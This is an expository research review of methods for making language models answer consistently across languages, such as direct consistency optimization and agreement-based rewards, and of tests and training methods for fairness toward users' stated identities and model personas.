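Training on English answers can also fail when the answers are single letters. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*, tested a method that compares a model's answers in English and one other language. When they differ, it trains the model to prefer a translation of the English answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy rose by 13.4 points on a test where the answers are names, such as those of capital cities. On two tests where the answers are letters from A to D or A to E, accuracy fell by 11.3 and 12.6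 points, and the model's answers agreed less across languages. Qi and colleagues suggest that preferences between bare letters give the model too little meaning to learn from.

### Consistency as a round trip

Liu and colleagues define consistency without choosing a reference language. Take an English prompt $x_1$. Translate it into Swahili, let the model answer in Swahili, and translate the answer back. Repeating this many times gives a set of probabilities for English answers, which they compare with the probabilities the model gives when it answers $x_1$ directly. If $\pi$ is the model and $r$ gives the round-trip probabilities, the model is consistent on this prompt if

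$$D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x_1),\; r^{\,T}(\cdot \mid x_1)\big) \leq \varepsilon$$

for some positive number $T$, where $D$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. The same must hold for a round trip that starts in Swahili.

Applying the exponent $T$ means raising every round-trip probability to the power $T$ and rescaling. This changes how confident the answers are without changing their ranking, which allows for gaps like the one for "Paris". It also makes the definition quite lenient. With only two possible answers, some $T$ always makes the two sets of probabilities match exactly if both languages favor the same answer, so a model that is 51% sure of that answer in English and 99% sure in Swahili would count as perfectly consistent.

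### The product of two languages

To train for this kind of consistency, Liu and colleagues penalize the model for drifting from its original version and reward it for answers that the original would also have given in the other language. If $\rho$ is the original model, $x_2$ and $y_2$ are the translations of the prompt $x_1$ and the answer $y_1$, and translation is exactly reversible, the best possible model is

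$$\pi^*(y_1 \mid x_1) \propto \rho(y_1 \mid x_1)\,\rho(y_2 \mid x_2)^{\beta_1}, \qquad \pi^*(y_2 \mid x_2) \propto \rho(y_2 \mid x_2)\,\rho(y_1 \mid x_1)^{\beta_2}$$

Each language's new probabilities are its own multiplied by those of the other language. The strengths $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how much the other language affects each result.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.8 in English and 0.3 in Swahili. With both strengths at 1, the first answer gets $0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.24$ and the second $0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.14$. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives the first answer $0.24/0.38$, or about 0.63, in both languages.

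Other strengths favor one language. The table shows the probability of the first answer.

| English strength $\beta_1$ | Swahili strength $\beta_2$ | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.42 | 0.87 |

When the model defers more in Swahili, it gives the answer it favored in English in both languages, and when it defers more in English, it gives the other answer in both. In the last row, it defers too much in both languages, so the two answers swap and still differ.

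Liu and colleagues prove that the languages agree, as the paper defines agreement, if $\beta_1\beta_2 = 1$. With two possible answers, let $a$ and $b$ be the original log-odds of the first answer in English and Swahili. After training, the log-odds are $a + \beta_1 b$ in English and $b + \beta_2 a$ in Swahili. If $\beta_1\beta_2 = 1$, the Swahili log-odds equal $\beta_2$ times the English log-odds, so they have the same sign and the same answer is more likely in both languages. Its probability is the same in both languages only when both strengths, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, are 1.

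The product also makes the model more confident than averaging would. In the example, the product gives 0.63, while a geometric mean of the probabilities in the two languages would give 0.57. If the model gave an answer 0.8 in both languages, averaging would leave it at 0.8, but the product would raise it to 0.94. Some of this added confidence is probably unjustified, because the product treats the two languages as independent sources of evidence when both answers come from the same model, trained on overlapping facts.

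### Results of direct consistency optimization

The formula gives the ideal model explicitly, so training can fit the model's scores to it directly. Liu and colleagues call this *direct consistency optimization* (DCO). DCO needs translated questions with a set of candidate answers, but no labels showing which answer is right.

The DCO experiments used nine open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and three sets of questions that together cover 26 languages. The consistency measure compares a model's rankings of the candidate answers in two languages, giving most weight to the top of the ranking. Identical rankings score 100%, and two random rankings of four options would average about 38%. The table shows results for five models trained on 12 languages at once and tested on MMMLU, a translated version of the MMLU exam.

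| Model | Consistency | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.6 → 79.2 | 72.5 → 76.5 | 58.1 → 67.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.6 → 80.1 | 70.1 → 71.0 | 62.3 → 64.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.1 → 78.8 | 76.6 → 77.0 | 67.3 → 68.6 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 72.2 → 77.5 | 59.8 → 60.3 | 52.9 → 53.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9 → 70.3 | 57.3 → 64.8 | 45.8 → 53.4 |

A method that trains on the majority answer across languages did worse. It raised consistency by at most 4.2 points and never improved accuracy in English. Qi and colleagues found that such majority answers were right only 39% to 60% of the time, depending on the model and test.

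Accuracy can rise without an answer key because models tend to be less sure when they are wrong. Qwen2.5-14B spread its probability much more evenly over the options on questions it got wrong. When the probabilities from different languages are multiplied, an even spread has little effect on the result, so the answer usually comes from the language in which the model is confident. Liu and colleagues calculate that the ideal model would get 77.0% right. After training, accuracy nearly reached that level in English but was about nine points short in the other languages.

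Consistency may rise only because accuracy does, since a model that is always right always agrees with itself. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) therefore compares methods separately on pairs of answers where both are right, one is right or neither is. Liu and colleagues don't report this breakdown. Aya's consistency rose by 5.3 points while its accuracy hardly changed, so better accuracy can't explain that gain. It may explain part of the gain for Qwen2.5-14B.

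The strengths matter most when the models are much weaker in one language. The table shows Liu and colleagues' results for English paired with Yoruba, in which the models did very badly. Consistency was 45.7% before training.

| English strength | Yoruba strength | Consistency after training | Change in English accuracy | Change in Yoruba accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 57.2 | −15.9 | −1.2 |
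| 10 | 0.1 | 55.4 | −20.0 | −1.2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 51.7 | +3.0 | +1.4 |

The only setting that improved accuracy had the lowest consistency of the three. Swahili followed the same pattern, except that accuracy in Swahili itself rose slightly under every setting. A developer should therefore choose the strengths that give the highest accuracy on a small set of questions with known answers. Liu and colleagues advise favoring the more reliable language, which may not be English, and using equal strengths when the two are about equally reliable.

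The evidence is mixed on whether the gains carry over to other questions. After training on 390 microeconomics questions, Qwen2.5-14B became 10 to 11 points more consistent on anatomy, genetics and mathematics questions from the same exam. Qi and colleagues found almost no transfer from completing facts with names to answering multiple-choice questions. Transfer between two multiple-choice tests was better, at 4 to 7 points. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, DCO raised consistency by at least 6 points for every model and dataset in their comparison. The majority-answer method also raised it every time, but by at most 2.4 points. Several of the researchers had helped develop DCO.

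### Rewarding agreement with all languages combined

DCO needs a list of candidate answers, which a math problem doesn't have. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, use reinforcement learning instead. The model translates an English problem into ten other languages and solves each version 32 times. The reward for a solution with final answer $y$ is

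$$R = \log q(y)$$

where $q(y)$ is the share of solutions in all languages combined that end in $y$. If 60% of them end in 18 and 10% end in 24, a solution that ends in 18 gets −0.5 and one that ends in 24 gets −2.3, whatever language it is in. No language has a special role, and nobody supplies the right answer. The reward is highest when every language gives the most common answer, so this method works like a vote weighted by how often the model repeats itself.

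Elhady and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on 1,000 English problems and tested them on MGSM, a set of school math problems in 11 languages. The table shows average accuracy, including results for S1, a rival method that trains the model on English examples of long reasoning.

| Model size (parameters) | Original | S1 | Agreement across languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 33.1 | 37.6 | 40.9 |
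| 7 billion | 44.2 | 55.9 | 59.3 |
| 14 billion | 55.2 | 75.6 | 76.9 |

The gains were 7.8, 15.1 and 21.7 points. S1 came close on the largest model, but its solutions were about three times as long. However, the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 19.8% to 17.6% in Swahili, and the smallest model lost two points in English.

Part of the gain comes from more consistent answers within one language. When Elhady and colleagues rewarded only that consistency, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 4.6 points, compared with 15.4 when they rewarded agreement with a combined target drawn from all languages in the same experiment. The smallest model gained 5.6 and 7.8 points, so the other languages added much less. Using the English answers as the target gave gains of 16.8 points for the 7-billion model and 7.3 for the smallest. English was a slightly better target for the 7-billion model, whose English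 accuracy was at least 18 points above its accuracy in any other language, but the combined target was slightly better for the smallest. The combined target seems the safer choice when a developer doesn't know which language is most reliable.

### Agreeing on the answer and replying in the right language

A user who asks in German usually wants a reply in German. In the terms used for political requests, the reply's content should be invariant, staying the same whatever language the prompt is in, and its language should be equivariant, changing to match the prompt. Rewarding only the final answer does nothing to make the model reply in the prompt's language.

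In *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025), Huang, Ding and colleagues trained a small Qwen2.5 model on German math problems and rewarded correct answers. Its average accuracy on a test in six languages rose from 30.9% to 61.4%, but it answered none of the German questions in German because it had learned to reason in English or a mixture of languages. When the researchers gave half of the reward for using the language of the question, 99.9% of the replies to German questions were in German, and average accuracy fell to 52.0%. A similar model trained on Chinese problems lost 7.6 points when the prompt simply told it which language to use.

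The size of this loss is uncertain for larger models, and a reward that gives half its weight to language leaves the model less incentive to answer correctly. A developer could also let the model reason in any language and require only the final reply to match the language of the question. The user might then be unable to follow the reasoning but could still read the answer.

### Questions whose answer depends on place

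Agreement across languages is the wrong goal when the right answer depends on where the user is. Qi and colleagues give the example of asking whether to tip in a restaurant. The usual answer is "yes" in English and "no" in Japanese, so a model trained to give the same answer in both languages would mislead users of one of them.

Mor-Lan and colleagues tested how 32 models answer in such cases. They wrote 44 questions about matters such as emergency numbers and legal ages, translated them into 12 languages, and collected the right answers for 49 countries and regions. The questions never name a place. When asked in a language other than English, the models included the American answer in about 50% of replies, although it was also a correct local answer only 26% of the time.

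Much of this excess is fairly harmless. In 17.5% of replies, the model gave the right local answer and added the American one. In another 6.5%, the American answer replaced the local one. For example, a model asked in French when "the constitution" was signed gave the date of the American constitution. Training models to follow instructions made the American bias stronger, apparently because it taught them to list several answers, often including the American one.

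Language is weak evidence of where a user is. French is an official language in 29 countries, and a Spanish speaker in an emergency needs to call 112 in Spain but 911 in Mexico. Models tended to favor countries with more speakers, which is a reasonable guess but gives people in Honduras or Bolivia the wrong answer more often. A better reply gives the answer for the most likely countries and names them, or asks where the user is.

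As with framing, the language should affect the answer only when it supplies a missing fact. Once the user says "I'm in Mexico", the emergency number is 911 in every language, and giving a different number in another language is an error. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) uses conversations that hint at the user's country in other ways. For example, the same temperature should be given as 104 °F to an American and 40 °C to a French user. As the title indicates, models often infer the country but don't adapt the answer to it.

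Tests can also treat a legitimate difference between languages as an error. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) describes medical tests that use Spanish doctors' answers as the answer key for every translation, without asking doctors elsewhere. A model that correctly followed another country's practice would lose marks wherever that practice differed from Spain's.

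So far, consistency training seems to do little damage to answers that should differ between languages. Qi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary factual questions and tested it on questions whose right answers differ between English and Chinese or between English and Persian. Accuracy never fell by more than 1.5 points. In a test with free-text answers about everyday life, most changes were small, but Gemma 3 4B lost 4.3 points in languages other than English after one kind of training.

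None of this training included questions whose answers should differ between languages, so it doesn't show the effect of training on a mixture. It is safer to leave such questions out or to name the place in every language version. Sorting them automatically is imperfect. When GPT-5.5 labeled the questions in *INCLUDE-2.0* by how the answer depends on place, it agreed with human annotators on 76% of a sample.

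## The identity of the user and the persona of the model

A prompt's language is one clue to who wrote it. Names, pronouns and hobbies are others, and for most requests they shouldn't affect the advice. If a developer deletes these clues to make a request neutral, the model may still infer an identity from what is left, or assume one by default.

### What remains after deleting a name

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) wrote 14,000 artificial conversations in which a user asks a small open model for everyday advice. Some users never said who they were but mentioned things that people stereotypically link to a group, such as beer for men or miso soup for Asian people. To find out what three models inferred, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. All three models inferred users' identities, especially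 gender and race, from the stereotypes.

Sometimes the stereotype even outweighed the identity the user had stated. One model treated a man as a woman after he discussed clothing design. Neplenbroek and colleagues could largely correct such errors by pushing the model's activations toward the stated identity, but the model still represented the user as having an identity.

Many models will guess a user's demographics even when a question contains no clues. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 questions such as "What should I know before going on a cruise?" and asked for the writer's gender, race, income level, location and education. The right response was that the question doesn't reveal these details. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 named a group almost every time, while GPT-5 nearly always declined. Most guesses were male, White, urban, well-off and educated.

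Because the models were prompted to guess, this is weak evidence that they make the same assumptions when they simply answer a question. *LUCid* (2026) provides more direct evidence about location. When a question depended on where the user lived and the prompt didn't include this, most replies assumed the United States or another Western country.

Deleting a name from a prompt removes the stated identity, but the model may still assume one. If a model assumes that users are White men unless told otherwise, training it to reply as it does when the name is missing would make its reply to White men the standard for everyone.

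### Counterfactual fairness and the swap test

Instead of looking for a neutral user, a tester can compare two stated identities. A prediction about a person is *counterfactually fair* if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Demir and colleagues start from a definition published in 2017:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}_{a} = o \mid Z = z, A = a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}_{a'} = o \mid Z = z, A = a)$$

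Here $A$ is the person's group, whose actual value is $a$, and $Z$ is everything else the system observes about them. $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ is the prediction the system would have made if the group had been $a'$, and $o$ is any possible outcome. Both sides concern the same person, with group $a$ on one side and $a'$ on the other.

Nobody can observe the same person in both groups, so testers use a *swap test* as an approximation. They change the name or the word that identifies the group, keep the rest of the prompt the same, and compare the replies. For free text, Demir and colleagues say the two prompts should lead to the same advice, assumptions and tone with about the same probability, though the wording can differ.

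A swap test checks less than the definition requires, because it leaves the user's writing style and choice of topics unchanged. Both might be different if the user had grown up in another group.

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, examined fairness toward the person using ChatGPT, as opposed to people it assesses, such as job applicants. ChatGPT can store users' names, and at the time it had the user's name in about 15% of chats. The study used 1.1 million real prompts from 66 common tasks to test six OpenAI models, changing only the stored name. GPT-4o then judged whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would reinforce a harmful stereotype.

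A single pair of replies is weak evidence of bias, because replies vary by chance. Suppose a model suggests an engineering project half the time and an education project the other half, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of pairs, the user with a man's name gets engineering and the user with a woman's name gets education, which looks like a stereotype. In another quarter, they get the reverse. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the rate of reversed pairs from the rate of stereotyped ones, which gives zero in this example.

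The researchers also hid from GPT-4o which user had received which reply. When they had revealed this, GPT-4o called almost any difference between the replies harmful, and often still did after they swapped the labels.

On a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. Open-ended tasks had higher rates. For story requests, the rate was above 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and below 1% for the other models. The researchers found no significant difference in reply quality by gender or race. The results for gender are more reliable than those for race, because GPT-4o's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.86 for gender but only 0.34 for comparisons of Hispanic and White names.

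### How a reward model can create a gap

Reinforcement learning reduced the rates of these harmful stereotypes by a factor of roughly 3 to 12 in the four models that Eloundou and colleagues examined before and after it. Demir and colleagues found the opposite in their own model and traced the problem to the *reward model*, which scores replies during training.

A reward model learns from people's choices between two replies to the same prompt. If $y^+$ is the reply people preferred and $y^-$ the other one, training minimizes

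$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ converts the difference into a probability. Only differences within one prompt matter, so adding five points to every score for that prompt would change nothing. As a result, scores for different prompts have no common scale.

To test how identity affects the scores, Demir and colleagues took replies that didn't mention race or gender and scored each one under both versions of its prompt. The reply was identical, so any difference in score had to come from the prompt. The table shows how many points higher the score was under the White or male version.

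| Comparison | All replies | Replies written for White or male users | Replies written for Black or female users |
|---|---|---|---|
| White minus Black | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Male minus female | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.09 |

The scores combine two effects. Prompts from White or male users have a general advantage of about 0.24 points. A reply also scores higher under the prompt it was written for, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender (half the difference between the last two columns).

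Ordinary reinforcement learning removes only the general advantage. Demir and colleagues used GRPO, which compares each reply's score with the average for its own prompt, so a constant added to every score for that prompt cancels. The bonus for tailored replies doesn't cancel, and GRPO never compares replies across the two prompts. Suppose a woman and a man ask the same question about saving money, and the reward model scores three replies as follows.

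| Reply | Score if a woman asks | Score if a man asks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm encouragement | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Technical list | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Plain advice | 5 | 5 | 5 |

GRPO would train the model to encourage women and give men the technical list, although they asked for the same thing.

OpenAI's results may differ because its models had a different starting point. Demir and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on 10,000 prompts that don't refer to people, so it had little bias to remove. OpenAI's models had no such preparation, and their later training may have included other measures against bias. The prompts also differed. Demir and colleagues' prompts state the user's or subject's identity outright, whereas ChatGPT's instructions for custom user profiles say that the profile is irrelevant to 99% of requests.

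### Four ways to link the two prompts

Demir and colleagues tried four additions to GRPO that connect the two versions of a prompt, $x$ and $x'$. The first, *response matching*, applies self-agreement training word by word, penalizing any difference between the model's next-word probabilities under the two prompts. This is too strict because it penalizes even a harmless change from "she" to "he".

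*Reward symmetrization* changes the scores instead. It gives a reply $y$ the average of its scores under both prompts:

$$r_{\text{pair}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[r(x, y) + r(x', \tau(y))\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is a set of fixed rules that swap words for race or gender in the reply, so "she can call her doctor" becomes "he can call his doctor". The rules don't change phrases such as "Black Friday". The method is a group average over two forms, like averaging a judge's verdict over both orders.

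In the savings example, symmetrization replaces each reply's two scores with their average, shown in the last column. Encouragement and the technical list now earn 6 points with either user, so the model no longer gains by matching them to gender. But plain advice, the only reply whose original scores were equal, earns 5. Symmetrization also doesn't compare the replies the two users receive, so a model that still encourages women and gives men the list earns 6 points every time.

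*Reward expectation matching* makes that comparison. If $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are the average scores of the replies to the two prompts, it adds the penalty

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu - \mu')^2$$

This raises the lower average and reduces the higher one. But the two averages come from different prompts, whose scores have no common scale. If the reward model adds 0.24 points to every reply for White users, identical replies produce a gap, and training would make the replies differ to close it. The penalty can also miss a real difference. In the savings example, if women get encouragement and men get the list, both replies are worth 10 points, so the gap is zero.

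*Transformed reward expectation matching* solves both problems by comparing the two sets of replies under the same prompt. With $y$ as a reply to $x$ and $y'$ as a reply to $x'$, the penalty is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x, y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x, \tau(y'))]\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x', y')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x', \tau(y))]\big)^2$$

Under the woman's prompt, the encouragement she received scores 10 and the list the man received, reworded for a woman, scores 2. The gap is 8 points, as it is under the man's prompt, so the penalty is 64. If both users get plain advice, the penalty is zero. Any amount the reward model adds to all scores for one prompt now cancels out.

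This version compares only the reward model's average scores, so it can't detect differences that don't affect those averages. Because $\tau$ follows simple word rules, it leaves names and indirect clues to identity unchanged.

### Results of the training

Demir and colleagues trained five versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open model: one with ordinary GRPO and one with each addition. They used only the prompt pairs they had labeled as calling for the same reply, about two thirds of the 2,582 pairs, and held out a quarter of these for testing in each run. Three other models graded the replies on four criteria:

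- whether the core advice would stay the same if the identity changed
- whether the reply assumed the same level of ability
- whether its tone was the same
- whether it avoided unrequested comments about the person's identity

Ordinary GRPO made the replies more helpful but widened the gaps between groups, and it had the lowest grade on all four criteria. The transformed version had the highest overall grade. All five versions had similar reward scores on prompts that don't refer to people, so the additions did little harm to general helpfulness. The table shows the typical faults that remained.

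| Training | What it compares between the prompts | Typical remaining faults |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | Nothing | Stereotypes, different advice and tone, invented-looking citations |
| Response matching | Next-word probabilities | Short phrases about identity, after which the replies drift apart |
| Reward symmetrization | One reply's scores under both prompts | Whole paragraphs of unrequested comments about identity |
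| Reward expectation matching | Average scores, each under its own prompt | Comments on identity or diversity for one group, different advice |
| Transformed version | Average scores under the same prompt | Brief disclaimers and comments |

As Demir and colleagues suggest, the comments that symmetrization added probably scored well under both prompts, so averaging did not remove the preference for them. In one case, a man and a woman asked about fixed and variable mortgage rates. The man got a plain comparison, but the woman's answer also included the claims that women often prefer fixed rates and that career interruptions make fixed rates a safer choice.

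Another request was for help finding a Medicare plan for a grandmother, described as either White or Black. After ordinary GRPO, the model recommended "culturally competent" support and a search for a "Black Medicare navigator" for the Black grandmother. After the transformed version, it gave the usual steps for choosing a plan in both cases.

Bias grew during training under every method, though more slowly than with ordinary GRPO, so none matched the starting model's invariance. But the starting model was also unhelpful, and there is less advice to vary when a model gives little of it.

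The study covers one small model, one reward model and two comparisons, Black with White and female with male. The grades are also indirect, because each grader read one reply and imagined the reply to the other prompt. When rating the starting model on these prompts, the three graders gave the same rating 81% of the time. But most ratings were near the top of the scale, and agreement corrected for chance was only 0.26, where 1 is perfect.

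### Why forced-choice tests missed these faults

Many fairness tests allow only a fixed set of answers. BBQ uses multiple-choice questions, and DiscrimEval uses yes-or-no questions about decisions such as whether to approve a loan. Response matching did well on such tests but clearly worse in free text. On BBQ, even the model trained with ordinary GRPO looked less biased than the starting model, although its open-ended replies had become worse on every criterion.

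Suppose two versions of a prompt lead to different words 0.5% of the time at each step. A one-word answer then differs on one question in 200. A 400-word reply has an 87% chance of differing somewhere, and everything after that point can then change too. Many such differences are harmless, but a test with one-word answers can't reveal the harmful ones. It also can't detect a change in tone or a paragraph of unwanted comments.

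Forced-choice tests can still reveal bias. DiscrimEval showed the largest gap between groups after ordinary GRPO, which matches the free-text grades. A poor result on such a test is a reason for concern, but a model that does well may still be biased in open-ended replies.

### Who decides when identity matters

A swap test needs a list of the requests for which identity shouldn't matter. Demir and colleagues call a pair of prompts *invariant* if the replies should be the same, *dependent* if they should differ, and *agnostic* if either is acceptable. Whoever labels a pair dependent must name the content that should differ, such as a health risk or a service available to only one group.

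Domain experts helped write the labeling policy, but GPT-5.6 Sol applied it to the individual pairs. Demir and colleagues plan to release the pairs without their grading rubrics, because they don't want to present their view of invariance as the established truth.

Dependence is also harder to train than invariance because a reply can differ from its counterpart in many acceptable ways, so no formula specifies the right difference. Demir and colleagues therefore applied their additions only to invariant pairs, even in a second experiment that also included dependent pairs. The graders found that replies to dependent prompts kept their quality with these additions but got worse under ordinary GRPO. However, the transformed version answered fewer multiple-choice questions correctly when the right answer required treating groups differently, and the gap on DiscrimEval grew as much as it did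 under ordinary GRPO.

Those multiple-choice questions come from *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025). *Difference awareness* is the ability to treat groups differently when the situation calls for it. For example, a US synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Reform Jews. The researchers reviewed 37 earlier fairness tests and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault.

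They score a model on 1,000 questions that call for a difference and 1,000 that don't:

$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{1000}, \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A + W}$$

$A$ is the number of questions in the first set on which the model picks the right group, and $W$ is the number in the second set on which it wrongly picks a group. A model with $A = 600$ and $W = 200$ has a DiffAware score of 60% and a CtxtAware score of 75%. A model that always treats groups alike has a DiffAware score of zero.

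GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B had nearly perfect scores on older fairness tests but rarely exceeded 75% on either DiffAware or CtxtAware. Telling models to be unbiased nearly always lowered DiffAware. Telling them to pay more attention to differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware, so neither instruction made them better at recognizing when a difference matters.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models can often recognize relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. Their method has the model decide whether the situation calls for different treatment before it answers the question. It had the best DiffAware score of five prompting methods in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test, with models as large as Kimi-K2.6. Making more distinctions everywhere can also raise DiffAware, so a developer should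 check CtxtAware as well. Giving models the correct first decision sometimes failed to improve their final answers, so that decision isn't always what goes wrong.

The harder problem is that people disagree about the answer key. One question in this collection asks whether there should be an effort to increase the number of Black or White Americans who teach at colleges. The keyed answer is Black Americans, because they are underrepresented in the job. Someone who opposes affirmative action would choose "no effort is needed for either group" and would not think they had misunderstood the situation. Wang and colleagues separate such value-based questions from factual ones like the synagogue example, and advise developers to choose tests whose values they share.

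People also disagree about whether suggested replies to everyday messages should adapt to social features. *"One-Size-Fits-All"?* (Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues, 2023) asked people how such replies should respond to names, family roles, countries, dialect and informal style. Those who wanted the replies to adapt cited social norms, cultural differences and the wish to accommodate the other person, while those who wanted them to stay the same worried about false assumptions or doubted that software could adapt appropriately.

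Some of these disputes don't need a general answer, because a user can say what they want. If someone asks for restaurants that serve their family's cuisine, a model should use that information. Eloundou and colleagues found that a model could recommend Asian restaurants because a user's name sounds Asian, which it has much less reason to do. On contested public questions, no user's preference settles the dispute, and a developer who labels a pair as invariant or dependent is taking a side.

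### The model's own persona

A developer can also give the model an identity, for example by telling it to answer as a nurse or a retired soldier. This *persona* can change much more than the style of the answers. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave seven open models 200,000 personas and had the models respond to the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, which places answers on a map with an economic and a social axis. Across the personas, the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters covered 14% to 35% of the map, and the largest covered up to 49%.

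Adding a right-wing authoritarian label to the persona moved every model in the expected direction, but adding a left-wing libertarian label moved three of the four smallest models the wrong way on the economic axis. Like other forced-choice tests, this one doesn't show how a persona would change an essay or a piece of advice.

A persona also doesn't reliably reproduce the views of the group it names. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, had 23 open models rate how polite, intimate or offensive various texts were, and compared the ratings with those of people from different groups. On average across groups, adding a persona hardly changed how closely the chat-tuned models' ratings matched people's, but it moved them closer to the ratings of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, especially for offensiveness. Asking a model to answer as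 a Black annotator can therefore give a worse estimate of Black annotators' views than using no persona.

Leaving the persona out doesn't make a model neutral. Without one, the models matched White and college-educated annotators best. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the gap between White and Black annotators was 0.089 for models with no chat training and 0.047 for chat-tuned ones. Chat training itself assigns a role. Eloundou and colleagues note that a model may not behave like a chatbot before fine-tuning, so the helpful assistant that users meet is a persona developers chose and trained.

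The default assistant is therefore a standard form, and a tester shouldn't use its answers as a neutral reference for other personas. The labels for user identity can also help with personas. An emergency number or a calculation's result should be the same whichever persona gives it, while the tone can suit the role. For opinions and ratings, a tester can run several personas alongside the default and report how much the answers vary.
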